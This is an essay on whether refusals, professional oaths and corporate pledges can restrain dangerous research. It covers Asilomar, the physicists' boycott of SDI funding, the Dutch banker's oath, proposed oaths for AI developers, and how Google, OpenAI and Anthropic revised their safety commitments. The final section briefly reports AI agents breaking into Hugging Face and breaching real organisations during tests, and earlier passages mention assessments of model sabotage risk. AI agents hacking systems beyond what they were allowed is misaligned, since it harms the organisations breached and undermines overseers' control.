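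Fredrickson's interagency committee asked for a new law to license laboratories and register their projects. Congressional committees approved two major bills in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Peterson attributes the failure partly to disagreements in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists, who wanted to keep oversight with NIH. These scientists' effort to protect their self-regulation helped leave companies without any binding rules.

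According to Johnson, most industries complied voluntarily. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, also instructed the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if the company had followed the guidelines. This gave companies developing new medicines a strong reason to comply, but not companies whose products did not need the agency's approval. Some states and cities passed their own rules.

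Britain avoided the problem by giving its Health and Safety Commission legal authority over industrial, government and university laboratories. In the United States, the organisers of Asilomar had invited researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle, and the conference's summary statement had warned that large-scale use in industry might cause serious problems. But neither the conference nor NIH could make companies obey.

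### Who set the agenda at Asilomar

Baltimore opened the conference by reminding participants that they were there to discuss how to do this research safely. They would not discuss biological warfare or whether scientists should do the research at all. The organisers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People. When he could not attend, he suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists.

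Critics have since objected to the guest list and the agenda. Peterson describes one group, including the historian Susan Wright, who think the scientists protected their tradition of governing themselves at the expense of democracy and the public good. People at the time also raised questions beyond laboratory safety. Some asked whether humans should alter the course of evolution. Others thought new technology would distract from social change, for example by producing more insulin when better diets could prevent many cases of diabetes.

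The narrow agenda probably helped participants reach agreement in a few days. Molecular biologists knew a lot about keeping bacteria inside a laboratory, but they had no comparable authority on whether society should want genetic engineering. Peterson similarly considers Asilomar a reasonable model for assessing an unfamiliar risk but a poor one for deciding whether to develop a technology.

Fredrickson held public meetings on the NIH guidelines, and non-scientists later filled a third of the seats on an enlarged advisory committee. But in 1982 the committee decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought a 1972 international treaty already prohibited this.

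Some commentators believe the Asilomar approach could work again if the research is new, nobody yet has a commercial interest in it, and few scientists would have to stop work. Missile defence in the 1980s was a less promising case for this approach, since the US government wanted the research and had plenty of money for it.

### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make Soviet nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. It was a large research programme rather than a working weapon, according to *Discursive Choices*, a study of the scientists' boycott. In May 1985 David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began campaigning against accepting SDI grants, the magazine Physics Today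 reported. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a petition at the University of Illinois.

In an abridged text of the pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, the signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that participating researchers would lend their institution's name to a scientifically dubious programme at a time when its supporters wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them, hoping to persuade the public and Congress not to support the programme.

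Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986. They included majorities in 59 physics departments that the organisers classed as research departments. Kogut said that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. Support varied widely, even among famous universities. In October 1985, NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 75% of Princeton's physicists had signed, while The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that only a third of Harvard's had.

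Some people with skills that SDI particularly needed were still interested. In November 1985, Physics Today reported an estimate by Cornell's director of electrical engineering that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had expressed interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams.

The pledge was also much easier for professors to sign than for staff at government and industrial laboratories, who typically had little control over their funding sources. For some of these staff, signing might have meant promising to resign. Opponents of SDI at these laboratories instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the program to exploratory research. AI company staff who refuse work may also face having to resign.

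Professors still took some risk. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, had told a Senate committee that he was not particularly interested in funding even basic research by people who were outspoken in rejecting his department's aims.

Some critics of the boycott worried about academic freedom. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signatories' concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in pressuring colleagues. A personal pledge doesn't stop anyone else from applying for SDI funding, but a young physicist might not feel free to apply if most of the people deciding on her promotion had signed. Some SDI opponents at Cornell had originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. The university's vice-president for research saw no real threat to people who wanted to do the work.

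### How much work a refusal prevents

When people refuse to do some work, others may do it instead. Let *r* be the share of the refused work that others do. The refusal then removes only (1 − *r*) of it. If the people who refuse would have done a share *p* of all the work, the total falls by:

*p* × (1 − *r*)

In an invented example, 100 equally productive researchers work on a weapon and 60 of them refuse to continue. If *r* is 0.9, other people do the work of 54 of the 60. The work of the remaining 6 goes undone, so the total falls by 6%, even though most of the researchers have refused.

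*r* depends on how much of the refused work gets done, which may be less than the share of jobs the employer fills. Suppose the employer replaces all 60 people, but each replacement does only 80% as much. Then *r* is 0.8 and the total work falls by 12%. If the skills are so scarce that others can do only 30% of the refused work, the total falls by 42%. The loss could be greater if the researchers depend on one another. Five people could stop the whole project if only they could make a part it needed.

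The biologists' experience shows that *r* can also depend on how many people refuse. When only Berg gave up his experiment, others planned to do it anyway. Two years later he asked the whole field to stop, and the people who might have replaced him apparently stopped too, so *r* was close to zero while the pause lasted.

For SDI, *r* was probably high. The programme's office said that researchers had sent it 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in early 1986, and that it could afford only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Even if half the applicants had withdrawn, the office would still have had five proposals for every grant. The figure came from SDI's own spokesman and doesn't measure the proposals' quality. But Gronlund also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

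The share of the work that the signatories could refuse, *p*, may also have been small. James Ionson, SDI's chief scientist, claimed that the vast majority of the signatories worked in fields irrelevant to the programme. Another SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme's research was basic research, the kind it was inviting universities to propose. In June 1986 Physics Today reported that the Pentagon was funding a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions.

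Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, apply similar reasoning to AI developers, who may lose their jobs to someone more willing if they refuse unethical work. They argue that under a binding professional code, other members of the profession would be highly unlikely to agree to do the work. Such a code would reduce *r* only if the employer could not hire outside the profession. They also propose compulsory licences for developers of medium- and high-risk AI systems.

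### Persuading Congress and the public

The physicists' pledge could succeed without directly reducing research. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that every application for SDI money would signal to Congress that scientists endorsed the programme, even if the applicant added disclaimers. If a Nobel laureate refuses a grant, another physicist may be able to do the research, but the programme still loses the laureate's endorsement.

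In the invented example, suppose that the 60 refusals also persuade Congress to cut the weapon's budget by a fifth, and that the remaining work falls in proportion. The total drops from 94 researchers' worth of work to about 75. The budget cut prevents roughly three times as much work as the refusals did directly, because it also reduces the work done by the people who replaced those who refused.

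People are more likely to believe a refusal if the person refusing gives something up. The Harvard Crimson argued that many signatories were acting against their material interests, since they could have used SDI money for projects they cared about. But if Ionson was right that most signatories worked in fields irrelevant to SDI, many of them had given up little.

It is hard to tell how much the pledge influenced Congress. Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members, while Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would have no impact on the programme. Neither was neutral. Public opinion changed only slightly in the pledge's first months. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, 62% of Americans thought in January 1985 that a Star Wars system could work, and 58% thought so in November. The pledge may have had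 nothing to do with this change.

The campaign had a clearer effect at Cornell. After it began, the university required anyone proposing SDI research to state in writing that Cornell did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity. This partly addressed Mermin's concern about endorsement without stopping anyone from applying.

The number of signatures was also an imperfect guide to what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed space weapons, paid for a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many physicists who opposed the programme therefore supported some of the research that the signatories were refusing to do. Congress could learn physicists' views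 more accurately from a survey than from a pledge, though respondents didn't have to give up any grants to take part.

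## Oaths for bankers and for AI developers

Most of the physicists who pledged to refuse missile-defence money worked at universities. Bank employees are in a position closer to that of safety researchers at AI companies, because both work for employers that can profit when staff put the company first. Since 2015 everyone who works for a Dutch bank has had to swear an oath of good conduct, and anyone who breaks it can lose the right to work in banking for up to three years.

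### What Dutch bank staff swear

Dutch consumers' trust in banks fell from 53% in 2009 to 26% in 2014, according to a survey cited in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the disciplinary system for bank staff. The banks' trade association first asked directors to sign a declaration about ethical conduct, and Parliament then made an oath compulsory for them from January 2013. In 2014 the association itself suggested that all bank employees take the oath and be subject to discipline, according to *Individual accountability, the new regime for banks in the Netherlands* (CMS Law-Now, 2015).

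*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) gives an English text of the Dutch banker's oath. Employees promise to work ethically and with care, and to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while making the customer's interests "central". They also promise to obey the rules that apply to them, keep confidences, not abuse their knowledge, and act openly. These promises apply only "within the boundaries of my function". Employees sign the text at a ceremony that their employer arranges, and may swear to God or make a secular promise. The Dutch Banking Association tells staff that by signing they also accept a code of conduct and the disciplinary rules.

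The law covers all employees of banks based in the Netherlands, as well as outside workers who do banking work or essential support work for them. In 2022 about 69,000 people worked for Dutch banks. Herregodts and colleagues interviewed one person at a bank who thought that covering everyone had diluted the system, and that it should apply to a coherent group with shared standards. Davis would probably agree, since a cashier and a programmer at the same bank do not belong to the same profession.

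In March 2016, Dutch researchers reported that two thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it (DutchNews.nl, *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister*, 2016). This is discouraging, but these staff had to swear the oath to keep their jobs, and people who make a promise voluntarily may take it more seriously.

### How a bank employee can lose the right to work

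Anyone may report a bank employee to the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement, an independent body that the banking association chose to run the system. The report must identify the employee and explain how she broke the code. The foundation's general director rejects unsuitable reports, such as those about conduct more than five years old, and investigates the rest. He can then drop the case, offer a settlement, or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. Three to five committee members hear each complaint in private, and either side may appeal.

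The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000, or ban someone from all or part of the banking sector for up to three years. Banks can consult a register of penalties before they hire someone. People can still report an employee after she has left the bank, as the Dutch Banking Association points out. These powers go well beyond the ACM's, since a banned employee cannot take the same job at another Dutch bank.

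By the end of 2023 the foundation had received 1,296 reports and the committee had issued 214 rulings, 76 of which concerned staff who had copied customers' signatures. Herregodts and colleagues excluded these so that one practice would not distort the figures, and examined 141 other published rulings. In 131 of them, the committee had upheld the complaint at least in part. It had imposed 101 bans, lasting from two weeks to three years.

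In an average year, a bank employee had about a 0.26% chance of being reported. The chance for an employee who had broken the oath could be much higher or lower, because nobody knows how many employees break it.

### Whom the system punishes

The first person punished was a loan officer, who received a six-month suspension because she had looked up customers' data without a business reason, according to NL Times' *Loan officer suspended as first Banker's Oath violator*. Similar snooping accounted for 42 of the 141 rulings. Another employee befriended an 85-year-old customer with mild dementia, took €4,750 from her account and gambled it away, according to NL Times' *Gambling, ethics issues prompt three dismissals over Banker's Oath violations* (2017).

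These things are wrong, but they did not cause the financial crisis, and banks hardly needed an oath to forbid them. The chair of the disciplinary committee told Herregodts and colleagues that the system was meant to examine whether staff put the customer's interests ahead of the bank's, and that the committee almost never gets such cases.

The main reason is probably that banks choose most of the cases. Customers and other outsiders submitted 905 of the 1,296 reports, but 95% of the complaints that reached the committee began with a report from a bank. Many of the outsiders had a dispute with the bank itself rather than with an individual banker. Banks have no common policy on what to report, and one large bank had reported 215 cases while another had reported only 5. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the accused had already left the bank where the misconduct took place, often after being dismissed.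 A bank has much less reason to report a manager who met his sales targets by selling customers bad products than to report a thief it has just dismissed.

The committee also considers the bank's policy, and in principle junior employees who follow it have not committed an offence. One interviewee thought it would be too much to expect someone in customer service to defy her employer whenever its policy conflicted with the oath. This approach is fair to junior staff, but it means the oath does little to restrain a bank whose own policy conflicts with it.

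Senior people have less of an excuse. In one case, an appeals committee reprimanded a bank's chief executive and two supervisory directors over a proposal for the chief executive's pay. An interviewee from a bank complained that the proposal had followed the bank's own policy, so the three had broken only a moral norm. But an oath would add very little if it were enforceable only against conduct that other rules already forbid. The case shows that the Dutch oath can apply to decisions by a bank's leaders, although such cases are rare.

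The general director told Herregodts and colleagues that larger failures are harder to pursue because many people contribute to them and he cannot simply pick one to blame. He thought it worth considering whether the system should cover banks as well as individuals. The same difficulty would arise at AI companies, where one team may design a weak test, a second may run it, and a third may summarise the results for executives, without any of them clearly breaking an oath.

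### Asking advisers about their oath

An oath might also influence the many employees whom nobody reports and who therefore never face a ruling. Weitzel and Kirchler tested whether reminding financial advisers of their oath changed the advice they gave. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 trained auditors posed as customers at 201 branches of two large Dutch banks.

Each auditor asked about borrowing €8,000 to buy a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings, with no specific plans for the money. A Dutch budgeting institute's calculator put the recommended reserve at about €3,800, so the customer could buy the car without a loan. The customer was better off using the savings, because loan interest was much higher than savings interest. The advisers received no commission, but selling a loan could help them meet targets and advance their careers.

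Weitzel and Kirchler randomly divided the branches into three groups of 67. In the control group, the auditors only asked for advice. In the second, they first said they had heard about the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. In the third, they complained that their own bank cared more about profits than customers, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests.

| What the auditor mentioned | Advisers who favoured the loan |
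|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.3% |
| Customers' interests | 35.8% |
| The oath | 29.9% |

Only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect. The question did not significantly change a second measure, how much more strongly advisers recommended borrowing than using savings, but neutral advice rose from 4.5% of visits to 17.9%. It seems that the question stopped some advisers from pushing the loan but did not get them to recommend using savings.

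Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath does more than make advisers think about customers' interests. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap between the two kinds of reminder is only four visits out of 67. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem better informed and more likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study in which auditors who appeared financially sophisticated received better advice.

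The experiment could not measure the effect of taking the oath, because every adviser had already taken it. Nearly half of those in the control group favoured the loan despite having sworn to make the customer's interests central, though perhaps even more would have done so without the oath. The results suggest that a promise works better when someone brings it up just before a decision. An AI company could easily try this by having its researchers repeat their promise at the meeting where they approve a safety report.

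### The wording of an oath

A much larger experiment did compare people who took an oath with people who did not. For *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Each player in the oath group took one of 21 versions that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected.

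Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If none of the oaths had worked, about one would probably have passed a conventional significance test by chance, so ten is good evidence that some oaths make people more honest. But the other eleven had no significant effect, even though experts had selected them.

Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary* reports that neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. Anyone writing an oath for AI developers should therefore test several versions, because one that sounds impressive may have no effect.

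Zickfeld and colleagues call honesty oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions", as quoted in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. That seems reasonable for tax forms and expense claims, where someone makes a promise and acts on it almost at once. A researcher who swears an oath at graduation may not have to act on it for ten years, and by then her job may be at stake. The players also knew exactly what honesty required of them, whereas a researcher may have to decide whether a disappointing test result is important enough to report.

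### When a promise holds

A simple condition brings together the effects of punishment and conscience. A person keeps a promise when

*p* × *c* + *m* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *c* is the penalty, *m* is the personal harm from breaking one's word, and *g* is the gain from breaking it. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) divides the personal harm into three parts: looking bad to the person one is dealing with, looking bad to onlookers, and thinking less of oneself.

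Suppose a bank adviser can earn an extra €2,000 by selling customers loans they do not need. She thinks she has a 1% chance of getting caught, in which case a ban would cost her €50,000 in pay. The expected penalty is 0.01 × €50,000 = €500, so she will keep her promise only if breaking it would bother her more than losing €1,500.

If the chance of getting caught rose to 4%, the expected penalty would be €2,000, and even a slight reluctance to break her word would be enough to stop her. But if the bank's policy told her to sell the loans, she would face almost no risk of a penalty, so her reluctance would have to outweigh the whole €2,000 gain.

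In Weitzel and Kirchler's experiment, the question about the oath may have increased *m* by making some advisers more uncomfortable about pushing the loan. It may also have increased *p*, if they suspected that this customer would complain.

*m* is fixed in the model, but people can talk themselves out of feeling guilty, especially if the promise is vague. An adviser may tell herself that the customer will be glad to have kept his savings. She may also feel less guilty if all her colleagues sell the same loans. And she would be somewhat reluctant to mislead a customer even if she had never taken an oath, so only the extra reluctance is due to the oath.

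The model also omits what happens after someone keeps her promise. Her employer may dismiss her, in which case *g* should include the value of keeping her job as well as the bonus. Or the employer may give the work to a more willing colleague, in which case the oath has changed her conduct without preventing any harm.

### Oaths for people who build AI

People have proposed oaths for scientists for decades. Supporters included the philosopher Karl Popper and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Joseph Rotblat, but none of the oaths became universal. Siafakas, a professor of medicine at the University of Crete, suggests in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021) that these oaths came too late, after scientists had built nuclear weapons. He wants AI scientists to take an oath early in their careers, preferably at graduation or when they receive a licence.

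They would swear to make AI beneficial and safe, to declare conflicts of interest, and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons. They would also promise to take all necessary steps against professional misconduct even if their lives were in danger, far more than most people could honestly promise. Siafakas mentions losing the right to work in AI as a possible penalty, which would require something like Sharma's licensing scheme.

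In the Time article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Its nine promises include disclosing the sources of training data and not building systems designed to deceive. Engineers would also promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Taken literally, this might forbid publishing a model for download, since nobody can recall every copy. Suskind offers her text as a starting point for people who know the field better.

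The Oxford Oath is a public draft from OCTAI, a project on the University of Oxford's theology website. In OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, people take a religious or secular version of the oath before witnesses, promising to approach their work with humility, build "with restraint", and make their work "governable". These promises describe the character of a good developer and might help an honest person reflect. But two developers could release the same model, one after careful thought and one without any, and both could claim to have shown restraint.

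| Oath | A promise relevant to safety | Who could tell whether someone broke it | Who has taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siafakas | Never use AI to develop lethal weapons | Colleagues often could, but Siafakas leaves it to future institutions to judge cases | Siafakas names nobody |
| Suskind | Create nothing that people cannot oversee, control or reverse | Outside experts with access might, though they could disagree | Suskind names nobody |
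| Oxford Oath | Make one's work governable | Mainly the person who took it | OCTAI's draft lists no signatories and leaves formal swearing for later |

None of these proposals has a working procedure for complaints, so *p* × *c* is close to zero and whether people keep the oath depends almost entirely on their conscience, *m*. In the example, an adviser with no fear of punishment needed an *m* of €2,000 to keep the oath. An AI researcher may need a much larger *m*, because keeping the oath could mean giving up a highly paid job.

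A narrower promise can attract many signatures. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports that 3,806 individuals and 274 organisations had signed a pledge by June 2022 against letting machines decide to kill people. But the pledge mainly called on governments to act, so many signatories may have had nothing to give up.

### Identity and grounds for refusing

Critics doubt that an oath would achieve much. John Nosta, a member of Google Health's advisory board, told D'Agostino that it seemed more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought the comparison with medicine too weak to guide AI research.

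Supporters reply that an oath can shape how people see themselves, even if nobody enforces it. Suskind recited a medical oath beside her son when he entered medical school, and felt that she was joining a tradition larger than herself. She wants AI engineers to have the same experience. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist then visiting Google, told D'Agostino that oaths could formalise a community's standards. Researchers who take the same oath know what they can expect of one another, which might make it easier to object to a colleague's work.

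Siafakas also hopes that an oath would protect scientists from employers who want to misuse their work. If a manager asks a researcher to leave a failed test out of a report, she could answer that she has sworn not to, which may be easier than telling him she thinks he is dishonest. The oath would carry more weight if the company had arranged it, as Dutch banks do, because the manager could hardly dismiss it as a private matter.

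But under the Dutch system, a junior employee cannot credibly tell her manager that obeying him would end her career, because the committee normally excuses junior staff who follow bank policy. The letter that accompanies the Oxford Oath has a similar weakness. Those who sign it promise to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and acknowledge that people differ widely in their power to speak out. This makes allowances for people who cannot afford to lose their jobs, but a manager could use it to argue that the wise course is to keep quiet. A stricter rule would give junior researchers a better reason to refuse, but it would also punish some of them for decisions their employers made.

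Copying the Dutch system could even make it riskier for researchers to reveal danger. Dutch bank staff swear to keep information confidential, and four of the 2022 rulings concerned employees who took confidential or private data outside the bank's secure systems. An AI company that controlled most of the misconduct reports could use a similar promise against a researcher who took worrying test results to a regulator, while never reporting the manager who hid them.

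An oath for safety researchers would work better if it contained a few promises that someone else could check. For instance, a researcher could swear not to sign a safety report that omits a result she knows might change the decision to release a model. An outside body could compare the report with the company's dated test records. That body would need to accept complaints from her colleagues as well as her employer, and if a manager told her to leave out the result, it would need to treat that as a breach by the manager. The oath would also need to say explicitly that she may break confidentiality to take evidence of danger to a named public authority.

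## Safety promises made by AI companies

AI companies make safety promises, and researchers may choose an employer because of them. When Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in February 2026, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that people had relied on it when making career decisions. Google and OpenAI had disappointed some of their staff in similar ways.

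### Google's promise about weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which the company promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

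Google had written its AI principles alone and could change them without anyone else's agreement. In February 2025 it removed the list of things it would not build. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended the change in a company blog post, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, commitments that would allow some work on weapons.

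Google's staff had more leverage in 2018 because the company needed people to carry out a particular contract, and they could refuse. In 2025, Google needed almost no one's cooperation to delete a paragraph from its website. Employees who objected could protest or leave, but they had no specific task to refuse until the company took on military work that the old list would have ruled out.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

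In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Experiments on large models are expensive, so the promise was valuable to anyone thinking of joining.

The promise was also less generous than it sounded. "To date" fixed the amount in July 2023, however much computing power OpenAI bought later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and gave the team its 20 units at 5 a year. If the whole company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team would be getting 1% of that and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so nobody could show in the first year that OpenAI had broken it.

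In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Google had to publish new principles, but OpenAI's managers could let this promise lapse by turning down requests for computing time. The researchers could ask again or resign, and nobody outside the company could check the allocation.

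### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) made a much more detailed promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities required stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models but could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

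Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities every three months and each time the model's effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so a fourfold increase between tests should not carry it past that level. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It would resume if the warning proved false, after designing better tests, or once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

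Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that had no veto. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, conclude that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

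Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included some real protections for staff. They could report breaches anonymously to a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic promised to protect people who reported breaches and not to use contracts that stopped staff from raising safety concerns in public. But these channels mainly covered whether the company was following its policy. A researcher could report that it had skipped a required test, but if the board properly approved a new policy without that test, skipping it would no longer be a breach.

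Anthropic had already made smaller revisions to its policy, relaxing two requirements at about the time it was finding them hard to meet. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to cover, and the same month it began applying the safeguards for that level (Anthropic, 2026). Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic announced them openly.

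### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, since researchers at RAND had judged that even the most secure organisations could not yet reliably keep out the most capable state hackers.

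Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said which ones it would maintain whatever its competitors did. It turned some of the harder requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

People at Anthropic emphasised different reasons. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disagreed with this emphasis. In the post that started the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that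 he mainly wanted to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news (Karnofsky, 2026).

He thought one flaw of the old policy was that it distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause lasting years, everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. Events that February make this worry plausible. On the 10th, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. If it had decided that the model could, the policy would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold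 with a higher one and no longer required the written argument.

This supports Karnofsky's point that the rule put pressure on the people applying it. It also supports the critics, because Anthropic removed the requirement just as it was becoming hard to argue that it did not apply. However, the company had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material.

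The LessWrong commenters objected less to the new policy than to how people had described the old one. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He thought the claim that people had based decisions on the pledge was probably partly true, but said he had seen few specific examples. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

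### Promises that a company can rewrite

The condition for bankers, in which a person weighs the gain from breaking a promise against punishment and conscience, leaves out an option that companies have. A company can also change the promise. Let *K* be the cost of keeping it, *B* the expected cost of breaking it, and *R* the cost of revising it in public. A company that cares only about these costs will keep its promise when

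*K* < *B* and *K* < *R*

Suppose a company has promised to pause, and a long pause would cost it $5 billion. Secretly carrying on would cost $8 billion on average, given the chance of exposure. Announcing a new policy would cost $1 billion in lost trust and departing staff. The company would never break its promise, because revising it would cost less than either breaking or keeping it. A perfect record of compliance would therefore be weak evidence of what the company would do when a promise became expensive.

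Staff can raise *R*. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", because this makes it harder to keep and hire talented people. But *K* can rise much faster. In October 2026 an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. Anthropic reportedly could not cancel about 80% of this, or roughly $414 billion. It could still use the computers to serve existing customers during a pause, but it would be paying for growth that it had stopped. This falls far short of its 2023 promise to keep a pause affordable.

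Karnofsky replies that a promise nobody can revise may be worse. AI changes quickly, so a company may be bound to a rule that does little for safety. He thinks the old policy may have led Anthropic to put too much effort into preventing theft of its models and too little into ordinary security. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

He is right that such rules need to change as people learn more, but this does not mean the company should decide on the changes alone. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA when the dangers turned out to be small, but the laboratories it funded could not exempt themselves. Anthropic could likewise have given the Trust a veto over any change that weakened the policy. It could also have promised that a weaker rule would apply only to models it had not yet begun to train, so that a revision could never apply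 to the model that had prompted it.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception for reckless competitors, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because it was honest, and because the second would have given Anthropic an incentive to play down the risk it was adding. Letting an outside body decide when the exception applied would have reduced that incentive, but that body would still have faced the hard question of whether a pause would do any good while competitors carried on.

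Revisions can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, the company had issued five versions in less than five months, some with only minor changes.

A law could make a company pause even if it no longer wanted to, and could apply to its competitors as well. Anthropic says it wants effective government action, but according to Wiblin, a draft federal bill it circulated in 2026 would have made it very hard for the government to stop AI training. The commerce secretary would have had to persuade a single court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and any order to stop would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic might not trust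 a hostile administration with more discretion, but thinks states should then keep the power to act. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrode state laws.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepared its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

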